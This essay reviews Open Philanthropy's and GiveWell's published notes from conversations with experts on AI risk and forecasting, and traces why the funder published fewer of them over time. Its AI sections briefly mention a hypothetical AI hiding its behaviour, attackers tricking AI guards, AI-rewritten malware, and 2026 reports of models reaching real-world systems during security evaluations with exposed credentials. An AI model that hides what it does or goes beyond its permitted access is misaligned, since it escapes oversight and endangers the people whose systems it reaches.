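# Open Philanthropy's published notes from conversations with experts on AI and other causes

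## How the notes were made, and why most publication stopped

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco whose staff, in its early years, published summaries of their interviews with experts. These conversation notes cover topics including malaria nets, macroeconomic policy, forecasting and artificial intelligence. They paraphrase the main points an expert made in a call or meeting, and staff published each one only after the expert had approved it.

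The practice started at GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public and publishes its reasons. In late 2011 GiveWell began a partnership called GiveWell Labs with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to a history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. For most of its history, its staff worked mainly on giving away Good Ventures' money. On 18 November 2025 it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and a plan to help many more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

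Few funders publish their interviews. GiveWell published its own because readers otherwise had no way to check what it learned by phone. *Sharing notes from conversations*, its October 2012 blog post, explained that most of its information had once come from documents, which it could simply post, but that phone calls had taken up a larger share of its research as more people became willing to talk to its staff. Good Ventures made a broader case in *Notes from Key Conversations* (August 2012), arguing that many donors would give better if they could see honest, detailed information about other donors' giving and what charities had achieved. By then it had collected summaries of more than 20 conversations.

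### Trial and error

At first, GiveWell's staff wrote up a conversation if it had been informative, and only then asked the other person about publishing. This sometimes went fine, as with the eyeglasses charity VisionSpring in 2009, but in a couple of cases people complained that they had spoken frankly because nobody had mentioned publication, and that they now felt "ambushed". GiveWell had offered to let them edit the text, but the problem was being asked only after the conversation, so the staff made it a rule to discuss publication before every conversation.

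The remaining problem was the labour. Whoever had been on the call had to write the notes, edit them and send them for review, which took a lot of staff time as the number of calls grew. Posting the recordings would have avoided this work, but most of the people GiveWell suggested it to were uneasy (the economist William Easterly was an exception). Interviewees also disliked full transcripts, because they had to read and edit many pages of their own speech.

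The resulting procedure begins with an email, usually the one that schedules the call. The staff ask to take notes for the website and promise that the person will see the notes first, can keep anything confidential, can change anything, and can refuse publication altogether, "because we never want to create a disincentive for people to speak frankly". They also ask to record the call for internal use, so that they can listen instead of taking notes. Afterwards, a dedicated staff member uses the recording to write up the main points, which the interviewee then edits, approves or vetoes. Good Ventures helped to word the request and used the same procedure. GiveWell reported in 2012 that "the vast majority" of its conversations were leading to public notes.

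At least one outsider, Nick Beckstead, copied the idea. He was then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he kept a web page of his own interviews, giving people the same right to amend the notes or refuse publication. Unlike GiveWell, he usually added a line on why he had chosen each person. When he was looking into whether humans could ever colonise space, he explained that he had approached the science fiction writer Charles Stross because others had recommended him as one of the best-informed pessimists. Beckstead later joined Open Philanthropy, and his public notes moved to its website.

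### Four interviews in February 2014

Most of the notes on GiveWell's own list are about global health. The list has more than a dozen entries for Rob Mather of the Against Malaria Foundation, and others on deworming, alcohol policy and pesticide suicides. The partnership with Good Ventures led the interviewers to subjects well beyond global health.

In just over two weeks in February 2014, Alexander Berger, then an analyst and now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, interviewed four professors. GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock on February 12, 2014* (2014) is about forecasting, *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* is about AI, *A conversation with Justin Wolfers on February 26, 2014* is about macroeconomic policy, and *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* is also about AI. Berger brought Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in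 computer science, to the two AI interviews. The Mitchell interview was part of what GiveWell called a shallow investigation, a brief first look at a possible cause to decide whether to study it further.

Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan and the Brookings Institution, thought American economists were working in the wrong places. The Federal Reserve system had about a thousand with PhDs, most of them working on monetary policy, while the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Economic Council, which advise the president, had fewer than twenty between them. He would have kept a couple of hundred at the Federal Reserve and put many more in Congress and the White House. When the great recession hit, economists discovered how little they knew about exactly how taxes and spending should respond. Wolfers thought it was worse that politicians ignored even what economists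 agreed on, and he considered this the most important economic policy problem of the day.

He therefore suggested that a funder could pay to establish what economists agree on and present it to policymakers, through surveys of leading economists or small non-profit versions of the Congressional Budget Office. He was also keen on funding people early in their careers. As a graduate student he had attended a two-week summer programme in behavioural economics, which he rated as highly cost-effective, and he wanted a similar one linking macroeconomics to public policy. He cited a randomised trial of a mentoring workshop for women economists. Six years later, participants had published on average half a paper more in the *American Economic Review* than non-participants, and funding one such paper generally costs about $100,000. He was less keen on commissioning work from senior academics, since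 they might well have done much of it anyway.

Berger also asked about prediction tournaments in economics. Two weeks earlier, Tetlock had told him that these could help settle arguments over macroeconomic policy. Wolfers doubted that a tournament on measures such as GDP would help much, because forecasting them accurately seems to have little to do with understanding the economy. He saw some promise in tournaments of conditional predictions. GiveWell published both answers without resolving the disagreement.

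### What kind of evidence a note is

The notes are a few pages long. They begin with the participants and a short summary, go through the topics under headings, and often end with a list of other people worth talking to. According to a line near the top, GiveWell compiled the text as an overview of the interviewee's major points. So the wording is mostly GiveWell's, and much of the body states claims as fact without attributing them to the interviewee. The $100,000 figure above is one of these claims. It has no source and is best read as a number Wolfers gave on the phone.

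A bigger problem is that most of the questions are missing. The Tetlock, Mitchell and Wolfers notes each include only one. The question in the Mitchell notes is about the threat from extremely intelligent AI, so readers can see that GiveWell raised that subject. Under the other headings, readers can't tell who brought the topic up or how leading the question was, so they can't distinguish a worry the expert volunteered from a polite response to someone else's.

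Interviewees' review of the notes makes misquotation unlikely, which is valuable, but it also means that a note records what someone was happy to see on a public website. This may be milder than what they said on the call. By GiveWell's own account, its note-taker had become good at writing notes that were "highly likely to get approved with few changes", and a writer with that aim will presumably drop some awkward remarks before the interviewee sees a draft. Still, plenty of frank remarks were published. Wolfers let the notes include his comments to Berger that the Peterson Foundation spent millions of dollars a year campaigning against the budget deficit and seemed to have achieved relatively little, and that the Institute for New Economic Thinking had struggled for influence because it funded people too far outside the mainstream.

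GiveWell says on its list of conversations that staff edited some notes after the conversation to correct errors, add information or remove confidential details. The date in a title is the date of the conversation, but some of the content may have been added later.

GiveWell published no list of refusals, so outsiders can't check whether the people who refused publication held different views from those who agreed. If "the vast majority" did agree, the refusals can't distort the overall picture by much. They could easily matter for a subject like AI, though, where the funder did few early interviews.

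### The retreat from openness

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, initially had no patience for large funders who kept their reasoning confidential. In 2007 he wrote that when he looked at them, he saw "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time".

After seven years of trying to be transparent himself, Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Challenges of Transparency* that he was no longer puzzled that foundations said so little publicly. A sloppy public page could lose GiveWell the trust of readers, who rarely check footnotes. Writing about a grant meant writing about the organisation that received it, which might object. Because hardly anyone else published such material, staff had to explain the idea to each new partner. Much of the material took weeks or months to go from draft to publication. He still thought publishing was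 worth the trouble, partly because grantees corrected GiveWell's mistakes in the process.

By September 2016, Karnofsky had given up the aim of near-comprehensive disclosure for Open Philanthropy, as he explained in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky 2016). He thought GiveWell should keep that aim, because it exists to make recommendations to the public and asks people to follow them based on its published reasons. Open Philanthropy could back projects whose justification was too hard to set out fully in writing for the public.

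Two of his examples concerned AI. One was a pair of blog posts he had written earlier that year on why the risks from advanced AI were an outstanding philanthropic opportunity. They took more than 70 hours of his own time, plus other people's, and gave only a broad outline of a view that rested on many in-depth conversations with experts. The other was that some people might think the organisation alarmist about AI and others might think it obsessed with technology, so every public statement on the subject needed care. In other areas, particularly policy work, a detailed write-up could help a grantee's opponents anticipate its plans. Publishing also required extra staff work, because programme officers now wrote their grant recommendations for internal use only and other staff had to produce the public versions separately.

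Open Philanthropy still published conversation notes after this change, but on narrower terms. Staff would post them when a conversation seemed interesting or helpful for understanding the organisation's thinking, provided the interviewee was comfortable. But Karnofsky added that programme officers tended not to publish conversations with close contacts, which were sometimes sensitive and usually had a lot of context behind them. They were more likely to publish when investigating a particular question through a handful of interviews. This tendency matters more than the vetoes for anyone using the notes as evidence, because the people whose judgement the funder relied on most, and talked to most often, are the least likely to appear.

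A few months later, Karnofsky (2017) gave a further reason in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*. The organisation had published its reasoning in detail for nearly a decade, but he could hardly think of a case when a comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed its views. He said the useful criticism came from a small group of well-informed people, most of whom had some relationship with the staff anyway. He conceded it was also partly true that he had valued openness as an outsider who wanted information and lost interest once he became an insider.

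The readers who replied to Karnofsky mostly liked the essay, but quite a few were unhappy with its conclusion. One said that Open Philanthropy's published work had saved months of duplicated research. Another always started on a new area with the conversation notes and shallow reviews, and worried that if this knowledge moved into private networks, competent people without the right connections would lose access to it. Others thought Karnofsky was miscounting the sources of good criticism, because someone who read the public material, got interested and wrote to the staff would become an insider, and their criticism would then count as an insider's. He accepted that this had happened in some cases, but thought it justified publishing enough to attract such people rather than nearly everything.

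Vipul Naik, a frequent critic of the organisation's communications, posted the longest objection. He complained, among other things, that Karnofsky was drawing broad lessons about transparency from the few methods GiveWell had tried, and kept mentioning the downsides of openness without giving an example of actual damage. Karnofsky answered that he had only described his own experience. He added that public discourse had so far done the organisation little harm, and that he was trying to avoid risks he could see ahead. This was a large concession, because it meant that openness had taken up time but the damage to the organisation's reputation was mostly something he feared.

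The argument about feedback also applies rather poorly to conversation notes. In its standard email, GiveWell told interviewees that it wanted to publish "so that others can learn from our work", so the people to ask about the notes' value were the readers who started their research with them. Karnofsky said that he still preferred to share material when it seemed useful and had no significant downside. Many interviews with outside experts seem to meet both conditions.

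GiveWell itself kept up the practice until October 2023. It announced in *Notes from Research Conversations* (2023) that it would publish full notes less often, because its grant pages and programme reviews now explained what it believed and why. It would still cite conversations in those pages. This is sensible for readers who want to follow GiveWell's reasoning, but worse for those who want to know what the expert thought, since the parts of a conversation that GiveWell did not use now mostly stay private.

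The most recent explanation came in 2025, when Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving. In *The Story Behind Our New Name*, the director of communications wrote that around 2014 the organisation published notes "from nearly every conversation we had with experts", but that as it grew, "that kind of radical transparency didn't scale well". The director joined only in 2024, but this account agrees with what GiveWell reported in 2012.

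Growth is probably only part of the explanation, though. SoGive, a much smaller group that assesses charities, takes notes on its meetings with just 10 to 30 of them a year, and it also found that publishing the notes would have real drawbacks. Published documents have to meet a higher standard than internal ones, and above all SoGive wants charities to feel that they can speak openly. GiveWell was struggling with the same two problems before 2012, when it was small.

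### Where the notes are now

GiveWell's conversations page no longer carries the Open Philanthropy notes. A footnote there refers readers to Open Philanthropy's website, which has since become Coefficient Giving's. Each of the four interviews from February 2014 has a page on the new site, but these pages don't include the notes. For example, the page headed *Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science and Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering* consists of a date, two sentences on the topics and a "Read more" link. The dates also need checking. The page headed *Justin Wolfers, Professor of Economics and Public Policy, University of Michigan* is dated 25 June 2013, eight months before the interview date given in the note.

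The full Tetlock, Mitchell and Wolfers notes are still available as PDFs on Open Philanthropy's old web domain. A line at the foot of each directs readers to GiveWell's conversations page for other conversation notes.

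## What five AI researchers told the funder, 2014–2015

GiveWell's staff already knew the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged with it so little, according to Open Philanthropy's 2015 report from the investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Alexander Berger therefore asked some of these scientists.

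### Three professors, 2014

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, thought society had more serious problems than advanced AI, including its failure to use valuable data. Phones and websites were collecting records that could reveal which medical treatments work best, but privacy concerns limited their use, and companies rarely share data unless they expect to profit. In an epidemic of a very contagious disease, he suggested, location data from phones could identify everyone who had recently spent a long time near a newly diagnosed patient. Many governments tried something similar in 2020. Mitchell thought most people treated privacy as all or nothing and didn't realise how far privacy-preserving data mining could ease the trade-off between protecting data and using it.

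His other worry was computer viruses. A phone holds its owner's passwords and has a microphone and a camera, so a sophisticated virus could record conversations, move money, or impersonate the owner by email and then cut them off so they couldn't fix the damage. He expected machine learning to make viruses more sophisticated. He thought somebody would probably build the more damaging ones once they became possible, because unscrupulous people have clear incentives to improve viruses.

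When GiveWell asked about extremely intelligent AI, Mitchell applied the same test and reached the opposite conclusion. He thought a serious incident was less likely because researchers have few incentives to build a system that threatens society. The risk, in his view, was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, though he could imagine an accident in the very long run. His own program, the Never-Ending Language Learner, learned language passively, but researchers were interested in letting such programs act, perhaps by sending emails or hosting web pages. People could still mostly understand what these programs learned and why they made their decisions. A more sophisticated program might be harder to understand, and it might do unexpected harm if it had some motive to hide its behaviour. Mitchell thought it made sense to consider such questions "at least a little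 bit".

The weakness in his argument is that people who only want a powerful system could still build a dangerous one. The accident Mitchell himself describes starts this way, with researchers making a language program more capable.

Nine days later, Berger spoke with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had co-written the textbook that GiveWell cited in its question to Mitchell. Russell said the economic incentives to build powerful systems were immense, because even a marginal improvement in an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars. He expected a race to improve and deploy the technology once it existed, as with nuclear weapons, and thought regulators might struggle to keep up. He still thought AI would probably be good on balance, but that the range of possible outcomes was very wide.

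The danger Russell described lies in specifying a machine's goals. One approach is to write a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes so that the machine can pick the best one, but it is unclear how to write one that never ranks an unacceptable outcome highest. Training the machine with rewards has the same problem, because someone still has to define when it earns a reward. In GiveWell's notes, Russell applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip argument to both approaches. In that argument, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into paperclips. Bringing up children was the only available model for getting an intelligent being to behave fairly sensibly among humans, and Russell didn't know whether any of its principles would apply to machines.

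Russell was less worried about a machine that only judges whether statements are true, since it could do most of its harm only if people acted on its answers. In theory, it could check the design of a more capable machine before anyone built it. But someone would first have to define a safe design formally, and experts disagreed about whether this was possible. Russell also thought advanced AI would be much easier to police than engineered germs, because building it would take significant infrastructure and expertise, while nearly anyone can splice genes into bacteria in a rudimentary lab.

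Russell gave GiveWell several reasons why his colleagues gave little attention to the risks of AI. The subject sounded like science fiction, some researchers took any talk of risk as a technophobic attack on their field, and most were busy with more immediate problems. In the late 1990s he had run a workshop called "The Big Picture", which left him thinking that most people in the field weren't interested in the long-term effects of major advances. He said the key obstacle was that nobody had a technical framework for studying the risks, and he suggested putting about a dozen researchers together for a week or two to create one. They would then need a few years to publish it and get some useful results. After that, the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, might pay for a full programme, but he thought both were unlikely to do so sooner.

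Berger interviewed Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, one of three people Mitchell had suggested to GiveWell. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) lists crime as one important short-term risk. Dietterich said that intelligent malware that mutates over time had not yet appeared but was feasible, and that whoever released it probably wouldn't care how far the damage spread. He also described malware that imitates a bank's customers, and bots that spread false stories on social networks to move share prices.

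He was more sceptical about a runaway process in which machines keep making themselves more intelligent. He didn't rule it out, but he saw no evidence that it was likely. One of his reasons was that a system that keeps learning from experience eventually runs out of memory, and very few researchers were studying how machines could forget. Dietterich had worked on CALO, a DARPA-funded assistant, and several of its researchers went on to develop Apple's Siri. CALO could run for only about a week before filling its disks.

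This is a weak argument. Full disks are a good reason to doubt that a single program left running will grow without limit, but people who worry about runaway improvement mostly have in mind a machine that designs a better machine, which can have new disks.

Dietterich said most AI researchers thought artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with many of the same abilities as a human, was possible. He wasn't sure, though, that anyone would pay for it. He saw plenty of value in automating tasks that machines do better than people, but much less in automating what people already do well.

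He also said AI researchers might not be the right people to judge safety, just as the developers of jet propulsion weren't necessarily the right people to predict whether it would break speed records or power bombers. He therefore wanted a foundation to pay for meetings of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists, and suggested the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as organiser. He thought research grants would probably draw academics into safety work, although a funder might find the proposals hard to evaluate. He too hoped to interest the NSF in the long run.

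All three professors mentioned an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had convened. Mitchell cited it as an exception to the general lack of discussion. Russell said its main conclusion was that the technology was too far off to worry about. Dietterich, a panel member, found it interesting but said it produced few concrete results.

### Two graduate students, 2015

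Berger had been asking whether there was a problem, but by 2015 his colleagues were asking what a funder could do about it without making it worse.

Nick Beckstead discussed the effects of speeding up AI with Paul Christiano, then a PhD student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Paul Christiano, May 2, 2015* (2015) is a single page with three numbered points. Christiano thought faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that AI might help with other existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). He was highly uncertain about the overall effect.

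He was more confident that a funder who cared about safety would do good by entering the field, even if it funded some work that sped up very advanced AI, because its presence might push other researchers towards safety. He also favoured general improvements to the field, such as bringing in more talented researchers, which he thought would help most projects, including those on safety.

This advice depends a lot on Christiano's uncertainty about whether faster progress is bad. If it clearly were, a funder would have to weigh its influence on the field against the harm of speeding up progress. The same would apply to bringing in talent, since most new researchers would presumably not work on safety. The page gives no reason why Christiano expected the influence to outweigh the harm, and no estimate of the size of either.

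By spring 2015 Steinhardt was one of the funder's science advisers, as was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Holden Karnofsky interviewed them together with Chris Olah, another machine learning researcher, in two sessions for Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015). Steinhardt complained that a PhD student who wanted a top academic job needed about 15 first-author papers, which left little time to think deeply about anything. According to the notes, a philanthropist should get the field thinking about its effects on society rather than mainly accelerate it. Christiano told Beckstead something similar four days after the second session.

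In August, Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Steinhardt alone to find out whether any computer security research was going unfunded because it had no near-term use, even though it might take decades and could matter once AI was much more capable. The main answer in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a requirement. Computer scientists could do this for simple requirements, such as keeping a number within a range or preventing a program from reading forbidden parts of memory. They had no mathematical tools for specifying complicated requirements about the real world. Even the simple proofs could fail in practice, because attackers can use "side channels" that the mathematical description leaves out. Steinhardt expected this problem to get worse as systems became more complex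 and interacted more with the world.

He thought researchers would take up the problem if they had better tools, but noted that the most talented people were going into machine learning instead of security. He also worried that AI would let a small group of hackers do far more damage. With today's methods, a hacker who takes over a fleet of self-driving cars might send them all the same command, but an AI could give each car a different part in a coordinated attack. It could also help thieves make sense of stolen personal data and impersonate the victims.

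Two weeks earlier, Muehlhauser had put the same question to Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley also worried about side channels, but he wanted engineers to rebuild computer hardware from the ground up. He also warned that attackers might trick an AI guarding a system much as con artists trick people. Neither idea appears in Steinhardt's note, so the two experts set quite different priorities. If a funder chose research topics from a handful of such interviews, its choices would depend heavily on whom it interviewed.

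### How far they agreed

Only Mitchell put a number of years on the risks from advanced AI. Russell said AI risks needed attention now because progress had sped up and the case for waiting was weaker than five or ten years earlier, but he didn't predict when advanced AI would arrive. Dietterich described crime as a short-term risk and gave no date for general AI. In spring 2015, Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt listed progress they expected or hoped for in the next five years or so, such as better translation and self-driving cars, but the 2015 notes contain no date for general AI. The notes are therefore of little use as a survey of AI timelines. Even if Mitchell and Russell had agreed on a date, they could still have disagreed on what to do, because Russell expected the groundwork alone to take years.

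There was more agreement about what makes AI hard to control. Russell didn't know how to write down human values, and Steinhardt said nobody had the tools to specify complex requirements. Dietterich cited research on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. That research found the laws very difficult to implement because a machine can't easily tell whether an action will indirectly injure someone. Russell was talking about superintelligence, Steinhardt about computer security and Dietterich about robots, yet all three described the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what you want. Their agreement would be better evidence if Steinhardt hadn't sat in on Russell's interview the year before.

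Russell and Dietterich differed on who should do the work. Russell wanted a few researchers to turn the subject into a technical field before anyone else spent much on it. Dietterich wanted other disciplines involved because he doubted that AI researchers were the best judges of safety. He also thought grants could attract people. Russell's account suggests that the proposals would be hard to evaluate, because reviewers without an agreed framework have little to judge them against. Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for such research in 2015, well before Russell's plan called for large sums.

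The two professors also disagreed about autonomous weapons. Russell, who supported a ban, thought a meaningful treaty might still be possible because military thinkers were divided. Dietterich pointed out that violations could be hard to detect and that even invasive inspections might not work.

The five are not an independent sample of the field. Steinhardt helped interview Mitchell and Russell, then advised the funder, and was later interviewed himself. In that interview, he recommended talking to Mitchell. Mitchell and Russell both recommended Horvitz, but the 2015 report doesn't include him in its list of senior computer scientists with published conversation notes.

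### Their claims in late 2026

Dietterich was right about malware. Viruses that scramble their own code by fixed rules were already old in 2014, but in November 2025 Google described malware much closer to what he had in mind. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one program, PROMPTFLUX, uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour so that antivirus software won't recognise it. Geller (2025) reported in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* that Google had found at least five families of malware that use AI to change themselves and hide.

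Much AI-enabled malware was still experimental, and for a while it did little damage. The security company Palo Alto Networks examined 405 malware samples linked to AI for McBroom's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Kovacs (2026) noted in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* that only 12 had reached computers in real use. The company sells malware protection, so it has an interest in showing that existing defences work, but 12 out of 405 is still a small share.

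In late September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. But two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using AI agents to search for weak points quickly, cheaply and exhaustively. None of the weaknesses were new, and basic security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agency also thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

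This fits Steinhardt's prediction that AI would let small groups do more, but it complicates Mitchell's ranking. Viruses and advanced AI are now overlapping problems, and Mitchell treated them as separate, although he correctly expected machine learning to improve viruses.

Dietterich's doubts about the incentives for general AI now look mistaken. Russell, who expected immense incentives and a race, was much closer. By 2017 OpenAI, founded the year after Dietterich's interview, was trying to build AI smarter than humans and had $1 billion to spend. These details come from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its notes to a podcast with Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI. OpenAI was then a non-profit, so the money reflected its backers' ambitions more than market demand. But Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta now each spend billions of dollars a year on general models, and they sell or use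 them largely for work that people already do well, such as programming. Dietterich seems to have overlooked that a machine no better than a person can still be much cheaper and faster. The autumn's cyberattacks illustrate this, since the NCSC found that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability.

Mitchell's forecast is harder to assess. The 20 to 40 years he gave will end between 2034 and 2054. If he meant that advanced AI would cause no disaster in that time, the forecast could be refuted sooner but can't yet be confirmed. If he meant that experts would have no good reason to worry, he already looks wrong. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, concern among experts about major risks has become more widespread since 2015. Open Philanthropy is not a neutral source, because it has funded work on those risks for years.

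His reasoning is easier to judge than his dates. Mitchell thought the lack of incentives to build a dangerous system offered some protection, and he considered accidents a very long-run concern. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Because the evaluations tested hacking ability, the incidents don't show that the models had the kind of hidden motives Mitchell imagined. But they happened only twelve years after his interview, at companies that didn't want to build anything dangerous.

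## What forecasting experts told the funder, 2014–2016

A week before Tom Mitchell gave his long-range forecast of 20 to 40 years, Alexander Berger interviewed Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who thought such forecasts deserved very little trust. Tetlock had spent about two decades scoring political experts' predictions, which were often only slightly better than chance. He then co-led the Good Judgment Project, a team that easily won a geopolitical forecasting tournament for IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. He called the most accurate 2% of the team "superforecasters".

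According to GiveWell's notes, Tetlock told Berger that accuracy falls quickly as forecasts reach further ahead, and that experts struggle to predict outcomes five or more years away. He saw little or no evidence that anyone could reliably make non-trivial predictions several decades ahead, and said people had a long record of failing at it. He thought predictions about events beyond the forecaster's lifetime might be entertaining but weren't credible. He allowed a few exceptions, such as stock markets, which fluctuate from year to year but are easier to predict over long periods. If he was right, the survey of AI researchers that the funder cited in its 2015 report deserved little more weight than Mitchell's guess.

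Most of the interview was about accountability. Tetlock said pundits protect themselves by being vague, while intelligence agencies overcorrect, reporting too many threats after missing one and too few after a false alarm. He wanted rival camps to compete on small, checkable questions that bear on a large one. For instance, a dispute about China's intentions could become a question about how many Japanese people would die in a conflict with China within a set number of years.

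### Advice for a grantmaker

In March 2016 Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and their colleague Helen Toner asked Tetlock how the funder could improve its forecasts. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), mostly list techniques for doing so.

Open Philanthropy was already considering paying for software to help its staff practice calibration, and Tetlock thought this could be valuable. A well-calibrated person's 70% predictions come true about 70% of the time. Most people are overconfident, but they can improve by answering many questions, stating how sure they are and checking the results. Tetlock mentioned a company, Cultivate Labs, with a tool that shows users their Brier score.

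The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The score rewards honesty, since someone who believes there is an 80% chance can expect to average 0.16 by saying so, but 0.20 by claiming certainty. It also rewards knowledge, since someone who answers "50%" to every question will always score 0.25, even if they are perfectly calibrated.

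Tetlock also recommended the training that the Good Judgment Project gave its forecasters. In a randomised trial, it improved accuracy by about 10%, and the benefit lasted up to four years. But according to Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. The trial is therefore good evidence that training improves short-range forecasts, but much weaker evidence that it improves forecasts of the arrival of advanced AI.

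Tetlock suggested the Delphi method for teams. Team members anonymously submit estimates with their reasons, discuss them as a group, and then estimate again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. The estimates usually converge over several rounds, and Tetlock put the gain in accuracy at about 10%. Even simple averaging helps, because individual errors partly cancel out.

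He also warned that most forecasters give about the same probability whether a question covers three months or twelve. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening in any three months, its chance over a year is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Superforecasters tended to adjust for the length of the period, even before their guidelines mentioned it.

Tetlock recommended adversarial collaboration for disputes such as when strong AI will arrive. Each side proposes questions it expects to answer more accurately than its opponents, and a side wins by doing better on the questions its opponents chose. This is a demanding test, but it can only show which side better understands the next few years. Two people could agree about everything due to happen by 2020 and still disagree by decades about when strong AI will arrive.

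### A question cluster, worked through

For long-term goals, Tetlock mainly suggested the "Bayesian question cluster". The staff would list what they expected to see soon if the world were on the path they anticipated, forecast each item, and update as they learned the results.

As an invented example, suppose the staff start with a 30% chance that AI progress is fast. They choose an indicator with a 60% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The overall chance of seeing it is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32. If it appears, the probability of fast progress rises to 0.18 / 0.32, or about 56%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.12 / 0.68, or about 18%. Seeing a second indicator of the same strength would raise the 56% to 79%, but only if the two were independent, and AI achievements often share a cause.

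Tetlock gave two possible indicators of AI progress fast enough to disrupt labour markets significantly. One was a recent victory by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The other was driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. By that date Uber was carrying passengers in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh and around Phoenix, but an employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over.

The notes don't define "driverless", so it isn't clear whether this counts. In ordinary English a car with someone in the driver's seat isn't driverless, so the indicator probably failed. With the invented numbers, the same evidence would now put a strict reader at 18% and a lenient one at 56%. The lenient reader should have started with different numbers, because supervised cars were much easier to build and so more likely to appear even if progress was slow.

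The 60% and 20% are themselves guesses about how a long-term trend will show up early on, and nobody can check them until the trend has played out. Clusters make the reasoning explicit and give staff something to score within a year or two, but they still depend on long-range judgement.

### Wright's case against numbers

George Wright, a professor of strategy at the University of Strathclyde, considered long-term probabilistic forecasting extremely unlikely to succeed and thought planners should give it up. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. George Wright, April 7, 2016* (2016), he accepted that short-term probabilistic forecasts can work. Weather forecasters are good at them because they find out the next day whether they were right, and because people don't interfere with the weather.

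Wright's alternative was scenario thinking, in which planners describe several plausible futures and how each might come about. The aim is to challenge their assumptions and help them choose a strategy, so nobody scores the scenarios afterwards. He said one version of the method is formally based on the work of G. L. S. Shackle, who devised axioms for handling uncertainty without probabilities.

Muehlhauser had emailed Wright beforehand to ask if he knew of any forecasters who met nine criteria. Among other things, they had to have made serious forecasts between about 1970 and 2000, at least ten years ahead, with stated confidence levels, and had to have done more than extend an obvious trend. Muehlhauser admitted that perhaps nobody in history qualified. Wright knew of nobody, partly because people had not made long-term forecasts precisely enough to check. He mentioned one study of Delphi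 forecasts as a possible exception.

Wright and Tetlock largely agreed about the evidence and drew different lessons from it. Wright's method avoids false precision, but a grantmaker can hardly divide its money between preparing for different futures without some view of which is more likely. And because nobody can score scenarios, Wright had no way to show that his method leads to better decisions. He said planners choose between versions of it based on fit and practicality.

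### What the funder did next

Good Ventures' *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* dates the $500,000 grant to March 2016, the same month as the second interview, but Open Philanthropy traced the grant to an earlier tweet. In December 2015 Tetlock had posted about a project to turn pundits' vague predictions into numbers, and the staff wrote to ask about his funding. They also discussed a set of adversarial tournaments on polarised policy questions. Both projects resemble what he had described to Berger in 2014, when he also said that his IARPA money would run out in the summer of 2015. In its write-up, the funder credits the staff's familiarity with his research and doesn't cite the 2014 interview.

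When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that the pundit project or something like it would convert at least five more predictions by the end of 2016. A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so this forecast was useful only as part of a larger set.

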